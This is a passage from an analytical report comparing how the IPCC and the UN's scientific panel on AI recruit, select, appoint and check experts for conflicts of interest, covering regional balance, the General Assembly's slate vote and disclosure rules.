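The alliance could not completely replace the government. Many American authors used to come from federal agencies such as NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, quote the alliance's chair, Pamela McElwee, as saying that the number of federal scientists who put their names forward "dropped precipitously". She said this was because they felt they could not take on the role. An observer organisation that nominates a government scientist cannot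 protect that person from a disapproving employer.

The rescue also relied on some luck, in that at least one American university already had observer status. Only the IPCC plenary can admit new observer organisations, and it did not meet between the call opening in March and the April deadline. Without such a university, US scientists would have had to ask an international organisation or a Bureau member to nominate them. Researchers in a country with fewer well-funded universities could easily be in that position.

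On 7 January 2026, the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. The announcement changed little about how Americans become authors. The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) explains, but a government can leave in practice by no longer attending meetings, nominating experts or paying contributions. The United States had stopped all three almost a year earlier. The IPCC replied that participation remained open to every UN member.

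American authors have kept their posts because they never represented their government. In January 2026, AGU counted more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts in IPCC roles, including committee members. By then, the alliance had nominated 33 people for another IPCC report, on removing and storing carbon dioxide, and had raised money for travel. It was still running training sessions for reviewers in September 2026.

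The US withdrawal matters more for approving reports and funding the IPCC. As things stand, no US delegation will help settle the wording of the AR7 summaries. According to Harvey and Schonhardt, the United States gave the IPCC about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next largest donor. It gave nothing in 2025.

The loss of American money could harm authors from poorer countries more than Americans, who have charitable funding for their travel. In an August 2025 letter, the IPCC (2025) warned governments that it might be able to support travel for only a limited number of authors from developing countries and economies in transition, and that it could not guarantee this support would continue. The IPCC did not blame any one government, but the United States has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, by Carbon Brief's count,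 so the loss of its money must have made the shortage worse.

### When a government screens an open call

The UN invited individuals to apply, but governments could still collect and vet applications first. Algeria's ambassador to the UN passed the call on, and it reached universities as an official request for names. The request, published by the University of Jijel (2025), asked for at least seven applications from each regional conference of universities and at least ten from the national research directorate. Applications were due at noon on 20 October, and the secretary-general of the higher education ministry would then validate them before the official submission to the UN.

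The University of Setif, also in Algeria, gave its researchers similar instructions. Its *Call for Applications* (2025) told them to submit their files to their home institution for a "national validation step" before applying on the UN's website. This left them eleven fewer days to apply.

The UN did not require any of this. Portugal's national science agency, FCT, simply relayed the call and directed experts to the UN's form in its *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An Algerian professor could presumably have used that form without telling the ministry. But most academics would hesitate to bypass their employer's procedure for an unsalaried post, and the UN could not know who had decided not to apply.

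Algeria's numbers were minimums, so they may have brought in more applicants. A university that has to find several candidates will probably approach people who would never have seen a notice on a UN website. The validation step is more worrying, because it gave an official the chance to remove a candidate for political reasons. There is no public record of how many files the ministry rejected, if any.

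The promise of due consideration predictably led to some national screening, because a ministry that nominates people has to decide whom to support. Screening does less damage if candidates the ministry turns down can still apply on their own, but the Algerian instructions did not mention that option.

Government screening is an official part of the IPCC's system, so candidates know that it happens and can seek nomination through an observer organisation if they distrust their focal point. The UN's open call had no official gatekeeper, so it provided no alternative route for people who faced one in practice.

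### People whom both searches miss

Neither body pays its experts, which favours people whose employers will let them do the work during paid hours. The InterAcademy Partnership estimated that coordinating lead authors should expect to spend two and a half to three months on the work over three years, plus four week-long meetings. A professor at a wealthy university can often get a lighter teaching load to make time for this, but a consultant, a campaigner or a lecturer with five courses usually cannot. The UN's open call removed the need for a nominator, but a self-employed applicant would still have to give up income to serve.

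The requirement to apply in English also excludes some experts. The IPCC can defend it because its authors draft and revise long chapters together in English, and the UN AI Panel also needs a common language to write its reports. But AI systems work differently in different languages, and some of the people who know most about how they perform in Amharic or Quechua may not be comfortable writing an application in English. Accepting applications in all six official UN languages would have helped some of them, though it would have required translation.

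The InterAcademy Partnership told scientists from developing countries that relevant peer-reviewed papers were among the most important factors in IPCC selection, although local and Indigenous knowledge also mattered. Researchers whose libraries cannot afford the main journals find it harder to write such papers. The IPCC has arranged free access to some journals for its authors from developing countries, and its chair was negotiating with more publishers in late 2025, according to the IPCC (2025). This access helps scientists who have already been selected, but not those who were never nominated.

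The open call appears to have reached more countries than government nomination did. The UN's applicants came from more than 140 countries, so perhaps 50 member states had no applicants. Working Group II's nominees came from 117 countries, so at least 78 of the IPCC's 195 members had no nominees. The comparison is rough because the IPCC figure covers only one of its three working groups.

The IPCC's working groups tried to widen the pool of candidates before the deadline by holding almost 20 webinars in different languages, for regions such as Central Africa and the Pacific and for Indigenous peoples. Working Group II's nominations rose by about half compared with AR6, and those from Africa nearly doubled, from 101 to 191. The number of women nominated doubled, from 332 to 676. The webinars may have contributed to these increases, but they started on 31 March, more than halfway through the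 nomination period. One of the sessions for East Africa took place on 15 April, the day after Kenya's national deadline.

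## Choosing among the candidates: expertise, region, gender and discipline

The IPCC's working groups had eleven weeks to turn nominations for AR7 into author teams for 45 chapters, from the nomination deadline on 17 April 2025 to a session of the full IPCC Bureau on 2 July. The UN took about fourteen weeks, from the end of October to 4 February 2026, to narrow its applicants to a list of 40. The IPCC has published a fairly detailed account of its steps, while the UN has published only an outline.

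### The first sift

Each working group has a technical support unit that works for the group's Bureau. According to the IPCC, Working Group I's unit spent the week after the deadline compiling the nominations, preparing statistics and sorting nominees by expertise, using keywords the Bureau had agreed on. Working Group II's Bureau listed areas of expertise to match the outline that governments had approved in February.

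Until its fourth assessment, the IPCC chose authors before the outline was final, and the managers of the third assessment found that they lacked the expertise for some sections. Hughes describes this in *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a study of how IPCC reports are written that draws on interviews with participants.

In 2025 Bureau members went through the nominations and picked names, but each working group set them a different task.

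| Working group | Nominations | Chapters | First task for Bureau members |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1,019 | 10 | Identify 15 experts per chapter, including three possible coordinating lead authors |
| II | 1,541 | 20 | Pick 60 experts each, across the whole report |
| III | 1,211 | 15 | Rank nominees, aiming for one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor per chapter |

Few members can have read every file closely. Spending five minutes on each nomination would have taken a member of Working Group I 85 hours, and the first round lasted three weeks. The group therefore had its vice-chairs concentrate on particular chapters and its co-chairs on particular regions. This gave a good candidate two chances of being noticed, among specialists in the same field and among people from the same region.

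In Working Group II, a list of 60 names covered less than a quarter of the 249 posts, so members probably concentrated on fields they knew. That makes good use of their knowledge, but a chapter outside everyone's speciality could end up with few names. The IPCC reports that the co-chairs later went back to the full list of nominees to fill gaps in expertise and geography.

Working Group III's members ranked nominees independently for more than five weeks before meeting to discuss them. This gave members who rarely speak in meetings the same chance to put names forward as their more forceful colleagues.

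### Building the chapter teams

All three working groups chose the coordinating lead authors first. Once each chapter's pair is in place, the Bureau can see what the team still lacks. Working Group III also considered, according to the IPCC, whether candidates could coordinate an international team, which is hard to judge from a list of publications.

The co-chairs then drafted the teams, and the other Bureau members commented on them. In Working Group II, each draft came with statistics on the balance within each chapter and across the report. Both levels matter, since a report can have equal numbers of men and women overall and still have a chapter with only men. Members pointed out overlaps and gaps and suggested people to fill the gaps, and the co-chairs revised the list. The working group also sent an interim report to the IPCC's Gender Action Team.

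Working Groups I and III also looked at balance within regions. If every African author came from South Africa, the team could still be balanced by continent but know little about the Sahel. In June, a Working Group III co-chair told colleagues that the group had made a significant effort to choose people from countries that rarely have authors.

The working groups also competed for experts nominated to more than one of them. Co-chairs from different groups met in pairs to agree on which coordinating lead authors each group would get. An expert who became a lead author in one group could still serve as a contributing author in another. Working Group II also took on a limited number of the cities report's authors so that they could carry over what they had learned.

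Funding also limited the selection of experts. Governments approved 130 trips, paid for by the IPCC's trust fund, for Working Group II experts from developing countries and economies in transition. The group's Bureau took the funding limits into account when it considered geography.

Working Group II looked for review editors with considerable international stature or experience in senior IPCC roles. This left less room for newcomers, but experience is useful in a job that can involve thousands of comments. The group's vice-chairs took some of these posts, following earlier practice. They know the process well, but some of the people who chose the authors will also check those authors' work.

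Despite the aim of mixing old and new authors, the Bureaus chose former authors at a higher rate than newcomers. In Working Group I, 43% of nominees who had already served as a coordinating lead author, lead author or review editor won a place, compared with 14% of those who had not. In Working Group II the figures were 33% and 13%. Expertise may explain much of the gap, because former authors also tend to have longer publication records.

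Working Group I chose 26% of its female nominees and 16% of its male nominees. Working Group II chose 23% of its African nominees but only 9% of its Asian ones. Asia had almost twice as many nominees as Africa, and when selectors want a spread of regions, a candidate's chances depend partly on how many others come from the same region. These figures don't show how much of each gap came from a preference for balance and how much from differences in the strength of the candidates.

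### The meetings in Geneva

The three Working Group Bureaus met in Geneva from 30 June to complete their lists. They presented the lists to the full IPCC Bureau on 2 July, according to a letter to governments from the IPCC (2025).

The full Bureau had one day to choose among the candidates and select a separate task group on data. According to IPCC's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2025), the minutes of an Executive Committee meeting on 11 June, the Bureau would hear the proposals in the morning, refine them over lunch and finish in the afternoon. The working groups planned to bring lists their own Bureaus had already agreed, so the main choices came before that day.

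At the June meeting, someone stressed that the decision belonged to Bureau members and not to their governments' representatives, which suggests that government pressure was at least possible. Another comment was about the data group, whose draft list had no one from some subregions. The speaker warned that the IPCC might lose governments' funding and participation if they did not feel ownership of it.

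Working Group I had to replace two experts who declined their invitations. Replacing someone late is hard because losing a single member, such as a woman from South America, can upset a team's balance of gender, region and expertise at once.

Governments received the working groups' written accounts for their October plenary in Lima, two months after the authors took up their posts. The accounts compare AR7 with AR6 on the shares of women, newcomers and experts from developing countries, but they contain no comparable measure of the range of scientific views, which is part of the first of the four aims. Views are hard to count, and a Bureau might reasonably not want to label its authors as optimists or pessimists about carbon removal, for example. But governments would have trouble noticing that a dissenting school of economists had disappeared, though they can easily see a fall in the share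 of women.

### Whose judgement counts

The official accounts describe who received which list and when, but give less detail about what persuaded the people choosing. Hughes supplies some of that detail, mostly from interviews in 2010 and 2011, when the IPCC was choosing authors for its fifth assessment, and from documents on the sixth.

The support units first measured each candidate's scientific output, using citation counts and scores such as the h-index, which is 20 for a researcher who has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Some groups also used personal judgement. For the fifth assessment, Working Group II asked respected scientists about candidates, especially young ones the Bureau did not know. Organisers also contacted some people informally to encourage them to take part or to discuss a leading role.

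Citation scores are quick to compare and difficult for a government to manipulate, and a high score usually means that a scientist has influenced the field. However, Hughes argues that they favour scientists from rich countries for reasons other than ability. A 2003 survey of a major journal index found that English-speaking countries published 66% of its science journals and 85% of its social science journals. Researchers who write in a second language find it harder to publish in these journals. When Reuters ranked 1,000 leading climate scientists, only five were in Africa, and four of those were in South Africa.

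If the Bureau worked down a ranking by citation score, it would almost never reach an expert on rainfall in Chad. Hughes notes that selectors have adjusted their measures to suit regional conditions. Published accounts of the AR7 selection mention keywords, CVs and Bureau members' own rankings but not citation scores, so it is unclear how much citation scores mattered in 2025.

Personal influence also played a part. Some Bureau members told Hughes that their colleagues from developing countries were not forceful or articulate enough. In a questionnaire for the 2010 review of the IPCC, one member said they had tried to involve six colleagues from Working Group II's Bureau in choosing authors and other tasks. By this member's account, only one was "really helpful", two lacked the scientific knowledge and three were unprepared. Another participant thought that regional balance "spoils academic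 integrity, in some cases".

Hughes treats such remarks as evidence of a culture in which people mistake a lack of resources for a lack of interest. This is plausible because a member with no staff and a heavy teaching load will often arrive less prepared. But the complaints could also be partly accurate. Governments elect the Bureau with regional balance in mind, and some may have nominated people poorly suited to screening authors. A few critical remarks, mainly from one side, are too little evidence to show how common either problem was.

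The full Bureau sent back Working Group I's list for the fifth assessment, asking for more geographical balance. The people who had compiled it were frustrated and pointed out that many developing countries had nominated nobody. A survey about the fourth assessment supports their point. Half of the developing and transition countries that replied had made no nominations, and the countries that did not reply were probably even less active.

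In the IPCC's first two assessments, the chair from a developed country and the support unit did most of the work of compiling the teams. For AR7, every Bureau member had a say in the first round. The co-chairs still had the most influence because they drafted the lists that everyone else responded to, and defending a name already on a list is easier than adding a new one.

### The UN's review

Three UN bodies helped Secretary-General António Guterres assess the applications to the UN AI Panel. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, he credited an "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

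Guterres did not say what the review was independent of. It may have been free of influence from governments and companies, or the three bodies may have assessed the candidates separately. It was not independent of the UN, whose Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

At the IPCC, elected scientists choose the authors and then work with them for years, so they have a strong reason to avoid people who will not do the work. Their names are also public. The UN, by contrast, has not named the people who reviewed candidates for its AI panel or said whether any outside scientists helped. UN officials may be less attached to particular academic networks, which could help candidates outside them, but a specialist is more likely to notice that a famous researcher's recent work is weak.

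According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviewers first assessed all candidates for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields. The 40 names came from a second step, in which expertise was weighed alongside the resolution's other criteria. The first step may have set a pass mark, ranked the candidates or done something in between.

The Secretary-General sent the formal recommendation to the General Assembly as a note, listed as document A/80/619 on the web page for the Assembly's meeting of 12 February (UN, *Assemblée générale*, 2026). The UN's public explanations of the process did not include scores, the weights of the criteria or the number of applicants who passed the merit review. The UN probably made a shortlist, because the open call promised to contact "candidates under consideration", but it did not publish one.

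The UN could have published totals by region, gender and field for each stage of the selection. These would show, for example, whether the merit review had removed most African applicants before anyone considered balance. There are good reasons to keep individual scores private, since publishing them would embarrass unsuccessful applicants and might put people off applying next time. The IPCC does not publish its rankings either. The Group of 77 welcomed the list and Guterres's efforts on geography, and repeated that the selection should be transparent.

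The lack of figures also makes it hard to judge the nationality cap. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two people each from Germany and the United States, the most the rules allow. The cap may have kept out a third American who would have strengthened the panel, or the reviewers might have chosen only two anyway.

Comparing candidates from different disciplines must have been difficult. When Guterres announced the list, he named machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights among the members' fields (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). A leading human rights lawyer may have far fewer citations than an average machine learning researcher. The IPCC mostly avoids this problem by comparing people who want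 to work on the same chapter. The UN needed either a common standard for very different careers or a separate comparison within each field, and it has not disclosed which it used.

### What a balance rule costs

An invented example shows how much a balance rule can lower a team's average quality, and what that depends on. Suppose a chapter has four places and eight candidates, each scored out of 100. The five candidates from the North score 95, 93, 92, 90 and 78, and the three from the South score 88, 84 and 80. The chapter needs at least two people from the South and one groundwater specialist. Only the Northern candidate with 92 and the Southern candidate with 80 specialize in groundwater.

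| Rule | Best team | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 95, 93, 92, 90 | 92.5 | None |
| One specialist | 95, 93, 92, 90 | 92.5 | None |
| Two from the South | 95, 93, 88, 84 | 90 | 2.5 |
| Two from the South and one specialist | 95, 92, 88, 84 | 89.75 | 2.75 |

Requiring a specialist does not by itself lower the team's score, because the four highest scorers already include one. Once two places go to the South, the requirement lowers the score by a quarter of a point, because the specialist then takes a place from the candidate who scored 93. If the candidate from the South who scored 84 also knew about groundwater, the team in the third row would meet both rules without this further loss. This is why selectors so value people who fill several gaps at once.

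If a Southern candidate who scores 91 joins the pool, the four highest scores become 95, 93, 92 and 91, with an average of 92.75. The best team that meets both rules is 95, 92, 91 and 88, with an average of 91.5. The same rules now lower the average by 1.25 points instead of 2.75. One strong extra candidate more than halves the loss, which is a good reason to spend money on finding candidates before arguing about quotas.

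These figures treat the scores as exact, but real scores contain errors. In the original example, the two rules together replace candidates scoring 93 and 90 with candidates scoring 88 and 84, which lowers the team's average by 2.75 points. Suppose the reviewers scored each of the first pair three points too high and each of the second pair three points too low. Correcting these errors shifts the comparison by three points, which makes the balanced team slightly better. With the extra candidate, the rules replace only the person scoring 93 with the person scoring 88. The same errors then shift the comparison by 1.5 points, which is again more than the drop in the average.

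A consistent bias would shift all the affected scores in the same direction, which random errors would rarely do. If the scores relied on citations and undervalued every Southern candidate in the original example by six points, the balanced team's true average would be 92.75, higher than the 92.5 of the four people with the best scores. The balance rule would then have produced the more expert team. Nobody knows how large such a bias is in practice. It could also favor Southern candidates, if reviewers gave generous scores to people from regions they wanted to include.

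An average score also doesn't measure what each person adds to the team. A chapter with no groundwater specialist may get groundwater wrong, however brilliant its other authors are. Someone who knows the local data can be just as hard to replace, even if their individual score lowers the average.

### Merit first or balance first

Selectors can set a minimum standard and then seek balance among those who meet it, or they can reserve places for each group and fill them with the best candidates available. In the invented example, reserving two places for the South guarantees that two Southerners get in, even if the best of them scored 60. With a minimum score of 85, only one Southerner passes, so the selectors must either lower the standard or accept an unbalanced team.

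A less obvious weakness of a minimum standard is that selectors may ignore differences among the candidates who pass. If the minimum is 80, seven of the original eight candidates pass. Selectors who treat all seven as equally good might choose those who scored 92, 90, 84 and 80. This team meets every rule, with two Southerners and a specialist, but its average is 86.5. That is six points below the highest possible average, more than twice the loss with the best balanced team. To avoid that loss, selectors have to keep comparing scores after applying the minimum.

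The UN's order made sense because, with more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places, it should have been able to set a high standard and still have candidates from every region. The bigger risk was in the second step, where reviewers had to balance region, gender, discipline and government nominations, and could easily have overlooked small differences in expertise. The UN did mention expertise in that step, which is reassuring, but there is no public evidence of how much it counted.

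A strict minimum would work less well for an IPCC chapter on a narrow subject with only a few suitable nominees. The working groups considered expertise and balance together and revised their teams several times. This lets them accept a slightly weaker candidate who fills an important gap, or drop a balance aim in one chapter when meeting it would mean losing too much expertise. It also makes the decisions harder for an outsider to check, because candidates don't pass or fail at any single point.

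### Balance in each chapter or across the whole body

How much balance lowers the scores also depends on the size of the group that must be balanced. Suppose the invented chapter is joined by a second chapter, also with four places, whose four strongest candidates all come from the South. If half of the eight authors must be Southerners, the selectors can still choose the highest scorers for both chapters. If each chapter needs two Southerners, the first loses 2.5 points even before the selectors look for a specialist, and the second may lose points too.

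Balancing only the total is easier, but developing countries could then supply half of a report's authors and still have almost nobody on the chapters about climate models or the cost of cutting emissions. Those chapters would lack the range of experience that balance is supposed to bring. Working Group II checks the balance of both the whole report and each chapter. This is a sensible compromise because the group can accept less balance in a chapter with few qualified candidates while making sure the same kinds of people are not missing everywhere.

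The UN's selectors had no chapters to fill, so they only had to balance the panel as a whole. Balance within smaller groups may still become a problem when members divide up the work. A panel with equal numbers of men and women from every region can still set up a working group on AI safety made up mainly of men from North America and Europe, if those members know the subject best.

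## Appointing the experts: who has the final say

Governments elect the scientists who choose IPCC authors, but do not vote on the authors themselves. The Bureau's terms of reference leave it to these scientists to "develop and agree the list of authors", and the plenary receives an account afterwards. By contrast, the General Assembly itself appointed the members of the UN AI Panel, in one vote on a slate of 40 names. Formally, that gave governments the final say, but they could only accept or reject the Secretary-General's whole list.

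### Electing the people who choose

Only a government can nominate a candidate for the Bureau under the election rules in IPCC (2006), which governments last amended in 2022. A government should not nominate another country's citizen without that country's consent. A scientist who has fallen out with their own government therefore has almost no way to join the Bureau, though they can still become an author through an observer organisation.

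Governments fill each post separately, normally by secret ballot, and each government has one vote. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. If nobody gets that many, the top two go to a second ballot. Governments elect the IPCC chair first, then its three vice-chairs, then the co-chairs of the working groups and of a task force on greenhouse gas inventories, and finally the working group vice-chairs.

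Every region has a maximum number of seats. The chair, who holds the 34th seat, does not count towards any region's total.

| Region | Member governments | Bureau seats | Governments per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
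| Europe | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |

Once a region has filled its seats, its remaining candidates cannot stand in later ballots. If Europeans win several senior posts, fewer Europeans can become vice-chairs, and an outstanding specialist may not be elected because of the results for other posts. But every region has a member in each Working Group Bureau, because the IPCC adds a seat for any region that would otherwise have none. One co-chair of each group should also come from a developing country.

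These elections give a government some influence over the choice of authors but little control. A Working Group Bureau has nine or ten members, so a government whose candidate wins has helped to choose only one of the people who will go through the nominations. Governments also vote long before they can know whom the Bureau members will favour, since the Bureaus chose the AR7 authors two years after the cycle opened. Governments cannot easily punish the co-chairs, who have the most say over the author teams, because co-chairs normally serve only one term in that office. Vice-chairs can stand for a second term, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with the government that has to nominate them again.

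Governments also nominate authors, and later comment on the drafts and approve the summaries. But a government cannot remove an author it dislikes on its own at any stage. It would have to persuade a group of scientists from every region, and may well decide that this is not worth the effort because each author is one of hundreds.

### From the list to the vote

António Guterres presented his 40 names on 4 February 2026. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) quotes him saying the panel would help the world separate "fact from fakes, and science from slop". The idea of a panel came from a group of technologists and academics he convened in 2023.

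In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly promised to appoint the members "in a time-bound manner" but set no deadline. It also didn't specify what would happen if it rejected the list, or how a member who resigned would be replaced. Under the IPCC's rules, if anyone on its Bureau other than the chair leaves early, that person's region nominates a successor.

The Assembly voted on 12 February, eight days after Guterres presented the list. The recording of the meeting lasts 41 minutes and includes two other matters, according to the UN's *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026). Without a vote, the Assembly first appointed a Mexican and an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, which oversees UN agencies. It could have appointed the AI panel in the same way, but the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which each state's choice is public.

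According to the UN's meeting summary (2026), 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Some were probably absent, and a few may have lost their vote by falling too far behind on their UN contributions, but the summary does not include reasons. It also does not include an explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia of their positions.

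### The arguments on the day

The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. Its representative, whom the Associated Press identifies as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also criticised the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

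Most of these objections would have applied whichever 40 people were chosen. The UN General Assembly had created the panel without a vote less than six months earlier, when the United States could have asked for one. The transparency complaint did concern the selection, and it had some merit, because the UN had published neither a shortlist nor the names of the reviewers. Developing countries cared about transparency too, but Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, backed the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

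Uruguay also repeated the bloc's demand that developing countries be fairly included in decisions about AI. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a core issue. Iran wanted the panel to listen to developing countries.

The European Union put more weight on independence. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, called on the members to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it described as essential to the panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom said legitimacy also depended on rigour, integrity and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives. It urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

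Both camps from the 2025 negotiations could vote for the list, though they still had different concerns. Developing countries had won a geographically broad membership, and richer countries had kept governments from controlling the panel. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of technical, disciplinary and geographic perspectives and the range of levels of technological development. It regretted the request for a vote "on the list as a whole".

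Ukraine abstained in the vote on the panel's members because it had "serious reservations" about one of them, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. It alleged a possible conflict of interest. Ukraine supported the panel itself and was one of the 15 countries that joined the EU's statement welcoming it.

### One vote on forty names

Voting on the 40 candidates as a slate protects the balance of the group, which the Assembly could have upset by rejecting even one of them. If it had voted on each candidate separately, and each had an independent 99% chance of approval, the chance of all 40 being approved would have been about 67%. With a 95% chance each, it would have been about 13%, and the panel would have lost two members on average.

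In practice, objections would not be independent, because they would fall mostly on experts from countries in conflict with others. IISD lists Iran, Israel and Russia among the members' countries. If states had voted on each expert separately, a country's opponents could have campaigned against its expert, and that country might have retaliated against theirs. With a single slate, any state that wanted its own expert on the panel had to accept its rivals' experts too. Russia and China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia.

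A slate can also protect people who have made enemies in government. Maria Ressa told the Assembly in June that her government was no longer trying to jail her, according to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). If every member needed separate approval, the Secretary-General might leave a journalist with that history off the list to avoid a public defeat. But even with a slate, the Secretary-General has some reason to avoid very controversial people, because a large bloc's strong opposition to one candidate could lead the Assembly to reject the other 39 too.

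The main drawback of a slate is that states cannot act on what they know about one person. Ukraine considered Neznamov compromised, but it could only approve the whole panel, abstain, or vote against 39 other people to whom it had not objected. Its abstention had no effect on his appointment, and in the tally it looks the same as Tunisia's unexplained one. Weak candidates also benefit, because few governments would reject a whole panel over one mediocre appointment. The Assembly's vote was therefore a poor check on expertise, and the quality of each member depended almost entirely on the UN's earlier review.

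Inviting governments to comment in writing on a provisional list would have reduced this problem. Ukraine could then have raised its concern while Guterres still had time to investigate it or find someone else, and no state would have gained a veto. But inviting comments would also have given governments a new chance to lobby against people they disliked, so Guterres would have needed to ask for evidence and be willing to ignore unsupported objections.

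The IPCC does not face this all-or-nothing choice, because its Bureau members can replace one author and keep the rest of the team. They also share responsibility for the result, which makes it harder for a government to blame or pressure any one of them. But outsiders can rarely tell who argued for a particular author, whereas they know that Guterres recommended all 40 people on the UN panel.

The secret ballot also matters because a government that opposes a candidate for the IPCC Bureau can vote for someone else without anyone knowing. In the General Assembly, Ukraine could object only in public.

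### Balance and acceptance

Some supporters' statements are the best evidence that a balanced membership helped win the 117 to 2 vote. Mexico praised the balance directly, and the Group of 77 credited Guterres with ensuring broad geographical representation. The vote itself is weaker evidence, because states were voting on the panel as well as its members, and many had wanted such a panel for years. Nobody put an unbalanced list to the Assembly, so we can't know how many votes one would have lost.

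Having a national on the panel did not guarantee a state's support, and most of the states that voted in favour had none. The United States had two members and still voted against. It had also announced its withdrawal from the IPCC while dozens of Americans held posts there. China and Germany had two members each as well, so the 40 members came from at most 37 countries. Even if all of those except the United States voted in favour, at least 81 of the 117 votes in favour came from states with nobody on the panel. These states may have been satisfied with the regional balance, or may simply have wanted the panel to start work.

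Developing countries' support was also less complete than the Group of 77's statement might suggest. Oweke puts the bloc at 134 countries, so at least 17 of them did not vote for the list, or at least 44 if all 27 EU members voted in favour. A country that missed the vote did not necessarily oppose the list, but its absence is weak evidence of acceptance.

Governments seem to value having someone from their country on the panel. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, Brazil, Poland and the United Arab Emirates each spoke warmly of the member from their country. The United States did not speak. Uganda also has a member on the panel, but it still asked how the panel would use local data and scientific expertise from African countries. Indonesia urged the panel to engage researchers from the Global South.

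In late November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, describes it as a Russian draft in support of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States objected again, and so did the European Union, which had welcomed the panel in February. The list of members had not become less balanced since then, so the European objections probably had more to do with the text or with Russia's sponsorship.

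## Checking conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a technology often earn their living from it. Oweke writes that industry heavily funds AI research, and that four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. If the panel excluded everyone with such ties, it would lose people who have worked on advanced systems inside the companies, but if it includes them, readers may doubt any finding that suits an AI company. Governments disagreed about their own role in the panel, but by Oweke's account they widely agreed that it needed protection from these companies.

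The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of a conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel is. The problem is milder for the IPCC because universities and public institutes do most climate research, but some of its energy experts work for oil companies.

### How the IPCC checks its authors

Governments adopted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a review by the InterAcademy Council. According to a background paper by the IPCC (2011), the council had pointed to the rules of the US National Research Council, which distinguish conflicts of interest from strong opinions and keep disclosure forms confidential. The IPCC adopted both features. The American rules also include a test of how far authors would be reviewing their own work, which the IPCC's policy lacks. Such a test would be hard to apply, since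 the leading experts on a subject have usually written much of the literature.

The current policy, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, covers Bureau members, professional staff in the technical support units, and all authors and review editors whom the Working Group Bureaus select. It does not cover contributing authors, although they supply text.

Before their appointment, authors fill in the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) and send it to their working group's support unit. They answer questions about jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, paid testimony and seats on the boards of advocacy groups, and state who pays for their IPCC travel. Answering "yes" does not disqualify anyone. The Working Group Bureau must evaluate the form before the author starts work, and authors report any changes every year. The IPCC relies on authors' "professionalism,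 common sense, and honesty", and its policy includes no procedure for checking the answers independently.

The policy treats a strong opinion, such as an economist's conviction that nuclear power costs too much, as a bias, which selectors should balance by also choosing people who disagree. An economist who owns a large stake in a solar company may have a conflict of interest, because a favourable chapter could make that stake more valuable. Only current interests count, so a former oil executive with no remaining ties has no conflict.

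When the Bureau finds a conflict, it looks for a solution with the author. The author might sell the shares that cause the conflict, or agree to stay out of the discussions and decisions it affects. If the conflict can't be resolved, the author normally has to leave. The IPCC's Conflict of Interest Committee can make an exception for someone whose contribution is "unique", if it believes it can keep the conflict from harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

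Everything else stays confidential, and the IPCC destroys the records five years after the end of the assessment cycle. The public therefore learns of a conflict only when the committee decides to tolerate it. If an author avoids a conflict by sitting out the discussion of one section, readers of that section are never told.

The checkers are also not very independent of the people they check. A Working Group Bureau checks the forms of authors it has just chosen, and has an obvious reason not to change a team that took weeks to balance. Authors can ask the committee to review a decision, but the policy gives outsiders no such right. The committee consists of the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and co-chairs, plus two legal experts from the UN's environment and weather agencies. Members may not judge their own cases, but a co-chair may judge the case of an author they helped to select.

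### What the forms revealed

According to a review by the IPCC (2016), every Bureau member submitted a form in the committee's first years. In March 2013 the committee reviewed all 45 forms from the Bureau and the task force on greenhouse gas inventories and found no conflicts.

Many conflict-of-interest forms contained very little information. Before the 2015 elections, most early forms had "no" for all three questions then in use, with no explanation. The committee asked focal points, and then the candidates themselves, for more detail. It eventually received 87 forms, and for some candidates it had to work from their CVs instead. The review called members' repeated complaints "a sign of uneasiness with the system". The IPCC has since replaced the three questions with a much longer list.

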